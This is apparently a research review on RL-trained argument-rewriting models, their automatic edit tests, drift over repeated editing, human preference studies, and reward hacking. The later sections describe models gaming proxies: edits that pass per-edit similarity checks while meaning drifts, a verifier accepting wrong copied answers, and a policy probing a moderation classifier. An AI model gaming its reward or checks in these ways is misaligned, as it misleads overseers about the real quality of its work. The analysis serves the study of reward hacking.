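| All but fluency | 95.3 | 34.8 | 33.3 | 0.406 | 36.2 | 76.0% |
| All but conformity | 92.6 | 83.8 | 70.9 | 0.745 | 33.7 | 43.1% |
| All three | 91.5 | 75.7 | 66.9 | 0.742 | 38.5 | 42.2% |

Without edit tests in the reward, the policy changed 89.8% of the arguments from inappropriate to appropriate, but BERTScore fell to 0.326. This repeats the 2024 result with a newer model and GRPO in place of PPO, so neither the older model nor PPO was the cause. With all three tests in the reward, BERTScore stayed at 0.742. Both runs used the same starting model and algorithm, so the difference is good evidence that the tests together kept the text close to the original.

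They also kept the policy from fixing much. The trained model flips about 95 of the 225 test arguments (42.2%), compared with about 91 for the untrained model. Training mainly improved the edits themselves, raising the number that passed all three tests from 960 to 1,221. With only the passing edits applied, the trained model flips about 82 arguments and the untrained model about 67.

The pass rates come from the same three classifiers that supplied the reward, so they show little more than that the model learned to satisfy those classifiers. BERTScore and perplexity are more informative because they were not part of the reward.

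The policy trained with only the similarity test made edits that passed that test more often than the untrained model's, 95.1% against 82.3%, yet BERTScore for the whole argument fell from 0.707 to 0.376. One reason is that it made more edits. Dividing the number of passing edits by the share that passed gives about 13 edits per argument, up from about 8.

The other reason is that the test looks at one edit at a time. Take the invented sentence "People who eat meat are murderers", and two edits to it:

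- Replace "People who" with "Some people choose to". On its own, this gives "Some people choose to eat meat are murderers".
- Delete "are murderers". On its own, this gives "People who eat meat".

Each edit on its own produces a broken sentence that still resembles the original, so it could pass the similarity test. Together, the edits produce "Some people choose to eat meat", which is fluent but no longer contains the accusation. A policy can therefore split one large change into several small ones, and the program never compares the combined result with the original.

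The fluency test blocks this, because each edit alone breaks the sentence. That probably explains why removing the fluency test lowered BERTScore further (to 0.406) than removing the similarity test did (to 0.545), even though the similarity test was the one designed to preserve the original text.

It also explains why two measures of fluency give opposite results. When the reward measured only appropriateness, perplexity fell from 48.7 to 20.0, which normally indicates smoother text, but the share of edits that passed the fluency test also fell, from 65.9% to 48.9%. Perplexity is measured on the finished argument, while the fluency test checks each edit alone, so a smooth, generic rewrite made of edits that depend on each other does well on perplexity and badly on the fluency test.

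The evidence for including the conformity test in the reward is weak. When the reward left it out, 70.9% of edits passed all three tests, including conformity, compared with 66.9% under the full reward. BERTScore and the flip rate were about the same. Ziegenbein and colleagues conclude that every component contributes, and the full reward did produce more passing edits, 1,221 against 996. But when only the passing edits were applied, the full reward led to about four more flipped arguments, and each setting has only one result.

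The BERTScore of 0.376 includes the edits that failed. With only the passing edits, the similarity-only policy scored 0.828 and flipped as many arguments as the policy with the full reward, which scored 0.842. Discarding failed edits afterwards therefore removes most of the difference between the two policies, but it also removes nearly two-thirds of the similarity-only policy's edits.

### Eleven rounds of editing

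One round of editing left more than half of the arguments inappropriate, so Ziegenbein and colleagues fed the edited arguments back to the policy until the flip rate levelled off. They carried only the passing edits into the next round. The bracketed figures in the table also exclude failing edits from the round being reported.

| Round | Passing edits | Edits passing the fluency test | BERTScore | Flip rate |
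| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,221 | 75.7% | 0.742 (0.842) | 42.2% (36.4%) |
| 2 | 812 | 68.3% | 0.688 (0.764) | 46.7% (42.2%) |
| 3 | 656 | 64.5% | 0.650 (0.719) | 52.0% (46.2%) |
| 5 | 519 | 59.2% | 0.591 (0.651) | 59.6% (51.6%) |
| 8 | 370 | 48.7% | 0.539 (0.581) | 65.3% (60.4%) |
| 11 | 325 | 45.3% | 0.499 (0.540) | 66.2% (62.7%) |

Over the eleven rounds, the policy made 5,989 passing edits, or about 27 per argument. Even in the last round, 84.7% of its proposed edits passed the similarity test. But each round compares a sentence only with its latest version, so the author's own sentence drops out of the comparison after the first round. An invented example shows how an argument can lose its point this way:

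1. The council is wrong to close the library.
2. The council may be wrong to close the library.
3. The council may want to reconsider closing the library.
4. The council may want to consider all views on the library.

Each edit is small and grammatical, but it makes the text a little more open to other opinions, and the final version is no longer against the closure.

For a similarity score based on the angle between two vectors, it is possible to calculate how fast such changes can add up. A similarity of 0.6757 corresponds to an angle of about 47.5 degrees. Two edits in a row that each just pass, and that move the vector in the same direction, turn it by 95 degrees. The similarity to the original is then

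cos(95°) ≈ −0.09

which is lower than for two unrelated sentences in Google's examples. Real edits are usually much smaller. If each round has a similarity of 0.95 to the one before and the changes point in unrelated directions, the similarities multiply, and after eleven rounds about 0.95¹¹ = 0.57 remains. If all the changes point in the same direction, nothing remains after five. Training on appropriateness gives the changes a common direction, because in every round the policy moves the text towards what the classifier rates highly.

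Ziegenbein and colleagues interpret the fall in BERTScore as drift in meaning, and say that repeated editing moves the text towards generic appropriateness. That seems likely, but a low BERTScore doesn't prove it. Human writers scored only 0.391 on the metric in the 2024 evaluation, and human judges preferred the eleventh-round arguments to the first-round ones for overall quality.

They also say that fluency got worse, citing the fall in perplexity from 38.5 to 26.6. But their results table marks lower perplexity as better, so the fall suggests that fluency improved. The falling pass rate on the fluency test is better evidence of a decline, although part of it may come from the cleaner starting text, since an edit is more likely to harm a polished sentence than a clumsy one.

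### Other evidence on repeated rewriting

Small changes in the same direction have added up in other experiments too. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured whether language models change how certain a text sounds. In one case, a radiology report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and the paraphrase stated it as the explanation. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. When a Claude model paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20% sounded more certain than the original after one pass and 40% after five. But with scientific findings, most of the change came in the first pass. A policy trained for appropriateness might well drift the other way, towards hedging, because the classifier treats a lack of openness to other views as a fault.

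Documents can also degrade suddenly rather than gradually. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models make a change to a document and then undo it, ten times over. Even the best three lost about 25% of the content on average. A few severe errors caused most of the damage, and a test on each edit would be more likely to catch these than to catch a slow change of tone. Early scores predicted later ones poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 after two interactions, but 48.3 and 64.1 after twenty.

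Repeated paraphrasing alone doesn't always make a text drift. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), most models lost some similarity to the original in the first paraphrase and then mostly held steady. But in *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), 30 news documents quickly lost both their wording and meaning when models repeatedly rephrased them, and the loss was worse when different models took turns. Ziegenbein and colleagues report repeated rounds only for the policy with the full reward, so it's unclear how far untrained Llama would have drifted.

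### Comparison with the 2024 models and with GPT-5

The new policy made 1,221 passing edits, against 142 for the 2024 PPO model with equal weights. Most of that gap comes from the base model, not the reward. The 2024 models started from the original LLaMA of 2023, while the new policy started from Llama 3.1, which made 960 passing edits before any further training. Some of the remaining gap may come from how edits were extracted from the older models' whole-argument rewrites.

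The older models' flip rates also fell between the two papers, from 96.0% in 2024 to 72.0% in the new evaluation for the model trained on appropriateness alone, and from 82.7% to 55.1% for the equal-weight model. Ziegenbein and colleagues call the differences slight and attribute them to the formatting needed for extracting edits, but a drop of 24 points or more is not slight. It affects their claim that repeated editing comes close to full rewriting. The eleventh round of editing has a flip rate of 66.2%, which is close to 72.0% but far below 96.0% and the 89.8% of their own policy without edit tests.

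They also gave the editing prompt to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, with no further training:

| Model | Edits passing all three tests | BERTScore | Flip rate | Flip rate, passing edits only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1, full reward, one round | 66.9% | 0.742 | 42.2% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 49.9% | 0.675 | 51.1% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5 | 61.8% | 0.630 | 61.8% | 39.6% |

With all edits applied, GPT-5 flipped 61.8% of the arguments in a single pass. The small Llama model trained for the task needed six or seven rounds to reach that rate, and by then its BERTScore was 0.55 to 0.57, below GPT-5's 0.630. But the Llama's edits were more often fluent on their own (75.7% against 67.5%), which matters to an author who wants to accept only some of them.

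## Which rewrites do people prefer?

In both human evaluations of appropriateness rewriting, the version people liked best differed greatly from the original. Training on human preferences may therefore not correct any changes of meaning that people notice but automatic scores miss, because it would do so only if people preferred faithful rewrites.

### The 2024 ratings

Ziegenbein and colleagues hired 15 native English speakers to judge six rewrites of each of the 225 test arguments, five by language models and one by a human. In the first task, raters scored each rewrite from 1 to 5 on appropriateness, fluency, and how well it preserved the original's intent and content. In the second, they saw the original with two rewrites and chose the rewrite "better suited for a debate". The paper reports 4,050 judgments from the first task and 8,775 from the second, with five people judging each rewrite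 or pair. Here, w is the weight on appropriateness in the reward.

| Rewriter | Appropriate | Meaning kept | Fluent | Ranked first | Mean rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, w = 1 | 3.77 | 2.65 | 4.16 | 44.9% | 1.89 |
| PPO, w = 0.6 | 3.50 | 2.96 | 3.77 | 29.3% | 2.43 |
| Human writers | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3.82 | 19.6% | 3.18 |
| PPO, w = 0.5 | 3.15 | 3.38 | 3.34 | 2.7% | 4.01 |
| LLaMA before PPO | 3.22 | 4.17 | 3.40 | 3.1% | 4.32 |
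| PPO, w = 0.4 | 2.70 | 4.75 | 2.89 | 0.4% | 5.15 |

The model trained on appropriateness alone scored lowest for preserving meaning but had the best mean preference rank. The model that best preserved meaning (w = 0.4) was ranked last for 51.6% of the arguments. The order of preference was the reverse of the order for preserving meaning, except that the human writers and the equal-weight model were swapped.

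The marks for appropriateness and fluency put the six rewriters in the same order, so it is hard to tell whether the raters preferred civil arguments, well-written ones, or both. If the three marks count equally, the result changes, and the human writers come first with a geometric mean of 3.63, followed by LLaMA before PPO with 3.57 and then the four trained models. Whether reinforcement learning improved the rewrites therefore depends on which of the two tasks you go by.

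The human rewrites and the w = 0.6 model's rewrites had nearly the same BERTScore, but raters gave the human rewrites 3.48 for meaning and the model's 2.96. The human writers apparently changed about as much of the wording as the model did, while keeping more of what the author meant.

The correlation between raters in the ranking task was r = 0.31, which Ziegenbein and colleagues call moderate and close to that in other studies of subjective qualities. Squared, this is about 0.1, so one rater's choices explain only a tenth of the variation in another's. Averages over five raters and 225 arguments can still separate the models, especially when the best and worst are more than three ranks apart. But these averages describe readers as a group, and any one reader might well choose differently.

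Raters could also leave comments, and most of those about the winning model were positive. Some objected that a rewrite had reversed or neutralised the author's stance, either by changing a single word, such as "not", or by adding counterarguments and concluding that all points of view matter. Ziegenbein and colleagues describe these cases as rare and particularly relevant for short arguments. But optional comments don't reliably show how often errors occur. The model's average score of 2.65 for keeping the meaning suggests that losses were common, and the model lost the author's position in three of the five randomly chosen arguments that the paper prints.

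### The 2026 ratings

In 2026, Ziegenbein and colleagues ran two more studies, each with three native speakers. In the first, each rater scored 200 individual edits on four qualities, for a total of 2,400 ratings.

| Source of the edits | Similarity | Fluency | Conformity | Human-likeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO from 2024, equal weights | 3.13 | 3.48 | 3.75 | 3.97 |
| Llama 3.1, untrained | 4.29 | 4.38 | 4.21 | 4.42 |
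| Llama 3.1, full reward | 4.41 | 4.46 | 4.24 | 4.46 |

The trained policy significantly outperformed untrained Llama only on fluency, by 0.08 points. Its lead on similarity was larger, at 0.12, but could be due to chance. If the three systems supplied equal numbers of edits, each had only about 67, so the study could easily have missed a small improvement. The older model's edits scored fairly well on human-likeness (3.97) but much worse on similarity (3.13), so an edit can evidently look like a person's work while changing what the author said.

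In the second study, the raters compared whole arguments for overall quality. Each of the 100 arguments had four versions, and three people judged all six pairs of versions, for a total of 1,800 comparisons.

| Version | Ranked first | Ranked last | Mean rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full reward, after 11 rounds | 82% | 4% | 1.34 |
| Full reward, after one round | 9% | 10% | 2.37 |
| Llama 3.1, untrained | 8% | 14% | 2.65 |
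| PPO from 2024, equal weights | 1% | 72% | 3.64 |

The eleventh-round version ranked first among the four versions for 82 arguments out of 100. The paper describes this as coming first in 82% of comparisons, but the figure is its share of first places. Agreement was r = 0.55, higher than in 2024.

The raters preferred the eleventh-round version even though its BERTScore had fallen from 0.742 to 0.499. But they don't seem to like drift itself, since the PPO rewrites had a similar BERTScore, 0.436, and came last for 72 arguments. They probably preferred the newer system because it writes better, having started from a newer language model. The raters judged whole arguments only for overall quality, so their choices don't show how much of the fall in BERTScore was a real loss of meaning.

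The PPO model in both 2026 studies was the equal-weight one, which had ranked fourth of six in 2024. Ziegenbein and colleagues left out human rewrites and the 2024 favourite, the model trained on appropriateness alone. Repeated editing therefore beat the fourth-ranked model, but these studies don't show how it would do against the favourite. That comparison matters because the favourite won by the kind of wholesale rewriting that the 2026 method was meant to replace.

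### Civility, or the wording of the question?

Readers may care more about civility than fidelity, and they may be right to, since they have to read the comment. Moderators would otherwise usually delete it, and a civil version with half the author's point is more useful to a discussion than no comment at all. Ziegenbein and colleagues make a similar argument for using readers as judges, since inappropriate content can harm the people who see it.

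An example from the 2024 rating form supports this view. A pupil complains about the PE outfits and claims that the school chose them so that gay coaches can see the pupils' private parts. The rewrite says that the clothing can be "intrusive and distracting" and can draw attention to parts of the body. It omits the accusation, which a moderator would have good reason to remove.

The preference may also come from the question raters were asked. The 2024 instructions told them to act as moderators and described a debate that collapses into name-calling after one participant insults another. The instructions defined a lack of openness to other people's arguments as a fault. They listed preserving the meaning as one characteristic of a good rewrite, but they asked raters to choose the text most suitable for a debate, and a text that takes no side does well on that criterion. The winning model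 rewrote an argument for adoption after rape to say that each person's view deserves respect and that the decision should involve medical professionals. A moderator could accept this comment, but it no longer contains the author's position.

The raters could evidently recognise lost meaning, because they gave low marks for it when asked about it directly. So careless reading can't fully explain their preference. The question they were asked probably explains a good part of it, since the winner changes when meaning counts as much as the other two qualities. Neither study tested this directly by showing the same pairs to the same raters and asking which version the author would accept.

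The wording of the question matters in smaller evaluations too. *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (2025) had GPT-3.5 rewrite 35 toxic sentences from reviews of scientific papers. The stated aim was to reduce toxicity while keeping the criticism, but the evaluation question was whether the new sentence was less toxic, and 28 of the 35 passed. In one case, "I find this assumption absurd" became "I respectfully disagree with this assumption". The new sentence is less toxic but also a weaker criticism, and the question didn't cover whether the criticism was kept.

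### What the author would want

In all these studies, the judges read other people's words. Laugier and colleagues' crowdworkers read comments that strangers had posted on social media, although they were told that the systems were meant to suggest less rude phrasings, which sounds like help for the writer.

Ziegenbein and colleagues acknowledge that readers and writers may disagree. They consider it ethically doubtful to change a writer's text without the writer's agreement, and they say their 2024 system is not ready for real use. They also ask who would be responsible for information that a system adds or deletes without permission. For example, if a platform posts a rewrite with the invented claim that thousands of people are waiting to adopt a baby, other users will expect the named author to defend that claim.

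Ziegenbein and colleagues (2026) also warn of "tone policing", where people object to how someone speaks instead of addressing what they say. The standard for appropriate language comes from annotated data, which reflects cultural assumptions. A system that enforces this standard could suppress passionate or culturally specific ways of arguing, and marginalised groups could bear most of the burden. The human ratings can't show how large this risk is, because the papers don't break them down by the author's or rater's background.

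Ziegenbein and colleagues recommend that an author accept, reject or modify each edit. This answers the objection about consent, but readers most liked the eleventh-round arguments, which each came from about 27 edits that no author had approved. An author who reviewed those edits might well reject the ones that made the argument more open to the other side, and readers could then rank the final text lower.

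*In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026) studied people writing replies to hateful comments with and without suggestions from a language model. Participants could have the model improve a draft without changing its meaning or style, or ask it to leave a gap for an experience of their own. A questionnaire covered authenticity and whether they would feel comfortable posting a reply publicly under their own identity. Although answering a hateful comment is different from having one's own comment flagged by a moderator, an author's willingness to post a text under their own name is a better test of their consent than a stranger's opinion of its quality.

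### Learning a reward from preferences

When Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue book passages, they learned the reward from human preferences. People chose the best of four continuations, either the most "positive and happy" or the most "vividly descriptive". For a passage x and continuations y₁ to y₄, the reward model r treats the probability that a person picks continuation b as

exp(r(x, y_b)) / Σᵢ exp(r(x, yᵢ))

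and training adjusts r to make the actual choices as probable as possible.

About 5,000 human comparisons were enough to train the model for each style. Raters preferred the trained model to the original 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for description. They also preferred it 77% of the time to a model that had a sentiment classifier as its reward. The classifier may have done worse partly because it was trained on product reviews, which are not much like novels. The final judges came from the same labelling company as the people whose choices trained the model, and Ziegler and colleagues warn that such a test can't show whether those choices capture what matters.

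This task had no original text to preserve. The summarisation experiments are closer to rewriting, because a summary has to be faithful to its source. Raters had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying. After 60,000 comparisons, the policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Its summaries were accurate for 26 of 30 Reddit posts and 29 of 30 news articles. Raters preferred them to human-written summaries for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles.

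Ziegler and colleagues disagreed with their raters and thought the human summaries were better. They suspect that some raters checked for copying because it is a quick way to confirm accuracy. The summaries the raters preferred stayed too close to the source, which is the opposite of the fault in the 2024 argument rewrites. In both cases people rewarded qualities that were easy to see, and a reward model trained on their choices would learn to do the same.

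Training on preferences can also exaggerate them. Suppose readers choose a bland rewrite over a faithful one in 70% of pairs. A reward model fits this by giving the bland rewrite a reward that is higher by

log(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

With a KL coefficient of 0.2, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of writing the bland rewrite by exp(0.85 / 0.2), or about 70. If the reference model wrote the two versions equally often, the best policy would write the bland one almost 99% of the time. The 30% of readers who preferred the faithful version would hardly ever see it. The policy would match the readers' 70:30 split only at a coefficient of 1.

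One advantage of human feedback over a fixed classifier is that people can judge the policy's new outputs during training. Ziegler and colleagues found that this made no clear difference for style, but for summaries, raters preferred the resulting policy about two-thirds of the time to one whose reward model was trained only on ratings of the original model's outputs. Fresh ratings would help only with faults that raters object to, so they would not help with a bland rewrite that raters like.

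### A sign error that left the text fluent

One of these training runs went wrong in an instructive way. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so that the policy learned to produce what people liked least. A reversed reward would usually lead to incoherent text, because the KL penalty is part of the reward and would become a bonus for moving away from the original model. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. Presumably the two reversals cancelled for the penalty and left the policy maximising

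−r − β KL

When the reward's sign is flipped, the best policy under the formula given earlier is the original model with each output's probability weighted by exp(−r/β). Because the policy is still tied to the original model, its text stays natural whether training maximizes r or −r. Raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit continuations, so the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text.

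People were rating the outputs during this run, and their feedback made the problem worse because low ratings rewarded the policy. The researchers were asleep and discovered the error only when training had finished. OpenAI suggests that any rater should be able to stop a run that is going wrong. This was a programming mistake rather than gradual drift, and it was obvious to anyone who read the output. A policy that learned to neutralise arguments would be much harder to catch because its output would look like a success.

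### Learning from a user's edits

OpenAI also suggests asking people for a correction instead of a comparison, because people who disagree about which summary is better may still agree that a particular fault needs fixing. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) study corrections made by users who, unlike paid raters, have a stake in the result. A writing assistant produces a text y, and the user changes it to y′ before using it.

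Each edit can train a model in three ways. The model can learn to write y′ directly, learn to prefer y′ to y, or treat the amount of editing as a cost to reduce. Misra and colleagues prove that the three have different strengths, depending on the users, the data and the model. They therefore train several policies and let a selection rule try them out on new requests. At request t, the rule picks the policy with the lowest value of

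average editing cost − α √(log t / N)

where N is the number of times it has used that policy and α sets how much it explores. The second term favours policies that it has rarely tried. In tests on two writing domains, this combination did better than learning from any single kind of feedback.

The choice between the three would matter a great deal for rewriting. Suppose a system turns "The city should not close the library" into "The city should close the library", and the author puts the "not" back. The editing cost is one word, about the same as for fixing a typo, so this measure would be as insensitive to a reversed meaning as many similarity scores are. The same edit is very informative as a preference, because the two texts differ only in the "not" and training has to learn from that word.

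However, authors' edits have their own bias. Someone who accepts a rewrite without reading it closely makes no edits, and the method counts that rewrite as needing no correction. An angry author might restore the insult along with the "not", and a policy trained to avoid such edits would learn to leave insults in. The policy would need both authors' edits, which push it towards fidelity, and readers' preferences, which push it towards civility, to learn the whole task. Misra and colleagues ran their tests with simulated users, so we can't tell from their results how often real authors would correct a changed meaning or put an insult back.

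## When is a worse rewrite a case of reward hacking?

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the quality it is meant to measure gets worse. This can be hard to recognise in rewriting. Readers preferred some of the rewrites that had lost the author's position, so people can disagree about whether those rewrites were worse.

### Two formal definitions

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a proxy reward, which training uses, with a true reward, which represents what the designer wants. Write J(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

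J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then raises the measured reward and lowers the real one.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on that reward but lower with the owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would prefer to have the other two cleaned.

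Under this definition, a proxy that ranks every rewrite correctly can still be hacked if the policy can vary its output. Suppose a faithful rewrite has a true value of 1, a bland one 0.5 and an abusive one 0, while the proxy scores them 1, 0.9 and 0. The ranking is the same on both measures. A policy that writes the faithful version 80% of the time and the abusive one 20% of the time averages 0.8 on both. Switching to a policy that always writes the bland version raises the proxy score to 0.9 but lowers the true value to 0.5, so it counts as reward hacking.

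Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can mix outputs freely, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same score. Practically every reward used for rewriting fails this condition and is therefore hackable. They add that a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked, because that depends on which policies training finds.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider this definition too restrictive and judge a policy against its starting point. For them, a reward counts as a proxy only if it has a positive correlation with the true reward on the outputs of a base policy. Hacking occurs when the policy trained on the proxy ends up with a lower true reward than the base policy:

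J_true(π) < J_true(π_base)

This excludes training on the exact opposite of what one wants, since that was never a reasonable proxy. It also excludes training that brings only a mediocre improvement.

For rewriting, the natural base policy is the reference model, but someone still has to choose the true reward. In the human ratings that Ziegenbein and colleagues collected in 2024, the policy trained on appropriateness alone gained 0.55 points for appropriateness over LLaMA before PPO and lost 1.52 for keeping the meaning. If v is the share of the true reward that depends on meaning and the rest depends on appropriateness, the trained policy is worse than its starting point when

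1.52v > 0.55(1 − v)

which means v above about 0.27. Someone who gives meaning a third of the weight would say that the policy got worse, and someone who gives it a fifth would say that it improved. The same rewrites therefore can be reward hacking for an author and a success for a moderator.

### Omissions, trade-offs and scorer errors

A reward can produce a bad rewrite in three ways. The designer may have left out a criterion, or included every criterion but chosen weights that favour one at the expense of another. Or a scorer may give high marks to text that lacks the property the scorer is supposed to measure, and training may make that text more common.

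To tell these apart, split each score into the mark that a careful reader would give for the same property, qᵢ, and the scorer's error, eᵢ. With weights wᵢ, the change in reward over training is

ΔR = Σᵢ wᵢ Δqᵢ + Σᵢ wᵢ Δeᵢ

If the reward rises because the qualities it measures have improved, training worked as designed, even if the text got worse in other ways. The policy has exploited a flawed measure if those qualities stay the same or get worse and the reward rises only through measurement errors. Wang and colleagues similarly treat a language-model judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and define hacking as a rise in average bias while true quality stalls or falls.

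The test is to replace each score with a careful reader's mark, keep the formula, and check whether the bad rewrite still gets the higher reward. In the earlier library example, "The city should close the library" had a reward of 0.90 and "The library ought to stay open" had 0.80. If both were perfectly civil, their similarity scores were 0.8 and 0.6. A careful reader would give them 0 and 1 for meaning, which changes the rewards to 0.5 and 1.0. The wrong rewrite scored higher only because the similarity scores were inaccurate.

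Suppose the reward measures only civility, and the policy writes "Many people have views on the library." The classifier scores this highly, as would a careful reader judging only civility. Scoring civility more accurately would not help, because the designer left meaning out of the reward. Nor would it help if the reward included meaning but weighted civility so heavily that a bland rewrite outscored a faithful but slightly rude one.

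*RLDE*, a document-editing system, comes close to a controlled test of what happens when the reward omits a penalty. With the full reward, it preserved 93% of the meaning by its own measure. Without the penalty for lost meaning, that figure apparently fell to 62%, while the gain in readability, as scored by the formula, rose from 10.1 to 14.2 points. This rise gives no reason to think the readability formula was at fault.

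The line between a scorer error and a reward that leaves something out is not always sharp. A similarity score that barely changes when a rewrite drops a "not" has also left something out. I would still call that a scorer error, because people use the score to measure whether the meaning is preserved, and dropping the "not" reverses it. It isn't an error when an appropriateness score doesn't detect the same change, because nobody uses that score to measure meaning.

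A bad rewrite can also result from both a trade-off between parts of the reward and an error in measuring one of them. In a 2024 example, similarity made up 40% of the reward, and the policy turned an argument for adoption into an argument for a woman's right to choose. The weights favoured appropriateness, and BERTScore probably also overrated the new text's similarity to the original because it stayed on the topic.

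### Why some researchers call all of this hacking

Neither formal definition separates the three cases, because both compare only the totals. The robot that cleans only the attic is an example of omission. Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments cover omissions, priorities and measurement errors. In each, they trained a policy on a proxy without constraining it to stay near the base policy, then measured the true reward. Higher is better in every row, but the scales differ.

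| Setting | How the proxy differs from the true reward | Base policy | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic | Omits the political cost of some decisions | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Insulin doses for simulated patients | Gives priority to saving money on insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 |
| Self-driving cars in simulated traffic | Average speed instead of total commuting time | −2,280 | −57,380 |
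| Robot that waters tomatoes | Pays extra for standing where every tomato looks watered | 5.86 | 2.35 |
| Chatbot answers | A small reward model instead of a larger one | 16.37 | 9.16 |

The traffic policy shows why it is reasonable to use the term broadly. The cars learned to block the motorway's entry ramps, which let the traffic already on the motorway move fast and left everyone else waiting indefinitely. The speed measurements were accurate, but most people would readily call this hacking. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li and colleagues go further and use the term even when every score is legitimate and only the combination fails.

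Someone repairing the system has to know which of these happened, even though the original argument is lost in every case. A more accurate toxicity classifier won't add a criterion that the reward left out, and changing the weight on a similarity score won't make it detect a reversed meaning. If a policy trained only on an appropriateness reward loses the meaning of the text, that isn't evidence that the appropriateness classifier was bad.

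### Verdicts on five results

The table applies the narrow test, which is whether the policy exploited a scorer's error.

| Result | What rose | What fell | Exploited an error? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, appropriateness only (2024) | Classifier's verdict on appropriateness | Meaning kept | Not shown | The reward had no term for meaning, and raters also found the text more appropriate |
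| PPO, equal weights (2024) | Classifier's verdict on appropriateness | All three human marks | Possibly | Raters saw none of the classifier's gain, but their marks for appropriateness barely moved |
| GRPO, similarity as the only edit test (2026) | Share of edits that passed the similarity test | Similarity of the whole argument | Probably | Edits could pass one by one while the argument drifted |
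| Falling perplexity (2024 and 2026) | Predictability of the text | Distance from generic prose | No | Neither reward contained perplexity |
| Near-copies with one loaded word (2020) | Sentiment classifier's acceptance | Nothing else much changed | Yes | Acceptance collapsed when the added word was deleted |

The policy trained on appropriateness alone preserves meaning the least, but it is a weak example of reward hacking. Human ratings of appropriateness put the four PPO models in the same order as the classifier's judgments did. Ziegenbein and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that their classifiers measured the right properties. The agreement doesn't rule out some reward hacking, and they say it remains unclear how the classifier's accuracy affected their results. They also warn that someone could use such a policy to probe a platform's classifier and get unsuitable content past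 it.

The equal-weight policy looks more like reward hacking, although its rewrites were less extreme. The share of arguments that the classifiers accepted rose about 20 percentage points after PPO. Human raters gave the policy 3.15 for appropriateness, compared with 3.22 for LLaMA before PPO. Their scores for meaning and fluency also fell, so the policy did worse on everything they rated while its estimated reward rose. By those scores, it meets both formal definitions.

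I wouldn't put much weight on the gap of 0.07, which could easily be chance. The automatic figure for the untrained model also probably comes from a different set of arguments, and in direct comparisons readers ranked the trained policy slightly ahead. Still, a large gain on the classifier did not show up in the marks people gave for the same quality.

The 2026 GRPO policy whose edits were tested only for similarity got better at passing that test while the argument as a whole moved away from the original. The similarity score may have been accurate for every sentence, but edits that each stay close to the original can together change the argument, so the score did not show that the argument was preserved.

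But the policy with no edit tests drifted even further from the original, so the appropriateness reward caused the drift and the similarity test only failed to stop it. The only evidence of drift is a lower BERTScore, so a firm conclusion would require people to compare the meaning of the full original and rewritten arguments.

Falling perplexity is the easiest result to misread as reward hacking. Perplexity was not part of the reward, so the policy could not have exploited it, and the more predictable text was only a side effect. Perplexity did distort the overall score in 2024, but that is a fault in the evaluation.

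The strongest evidence of reward hacking comes from the sentiment experiments by Liu, Neubig and Wieting. Putting "great" in front of a review hardly changes the opinion it expresses, yet the classifier scored the result as a success. The Amazon policy's overuse of "game" is just as clear an example, because nobody could defend it as a designer's choice of reward weights.

### Experiments where the true reward is known

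Reward hacking is much easier to recognise when the experimenter has a second reward to treat as the truth. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made this a standard method in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as the truth, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimised a policy against the small ones. As the policy moved away from its starting point, its score from the small model kept rising, while its score from the large model rose at first and then fell. This over-optimisation curve means that a proxy can be useful early in training and harmful later.

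The true reward can also drop abruptly. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments with games and simulated environments in which it rose along with the proxy reward, then collapsed.

Laidlaw and colleagues' chatbot test follows Gao's design, with a large reward model standing in for the truth. They did not include a policy trained directly on that model because they found that enough training could hack it too. The large model was only harder to hack, and the same would be true of a large language-model judge used as the truth for rewriting.

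*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) avoided this problem by using a task with exact answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called a verifier accepts or rejects each response. The model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right last two digits and wrong ones before them, so copying the hint earned the full reward.

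They first trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the verifier would reject. Then they ran GRPO for 20 rounds. On new prompts, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the responses, but 2.2% were correct. About 98% of the accepted responses were therefore wrong.

A short calculation explains how acceptance can hide this. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and q the share of those that are wrong. The share of correct responses is p(1 − q), so it falls whenever

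p · (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of increase of p)

Measuring only acceptance can make a drop in correct responses look like an improvement. If acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while the share of accepted responses that are wrong rises from 50% to 70%, the share of all responses that are both accepted and correct falls from 30% to 24%.

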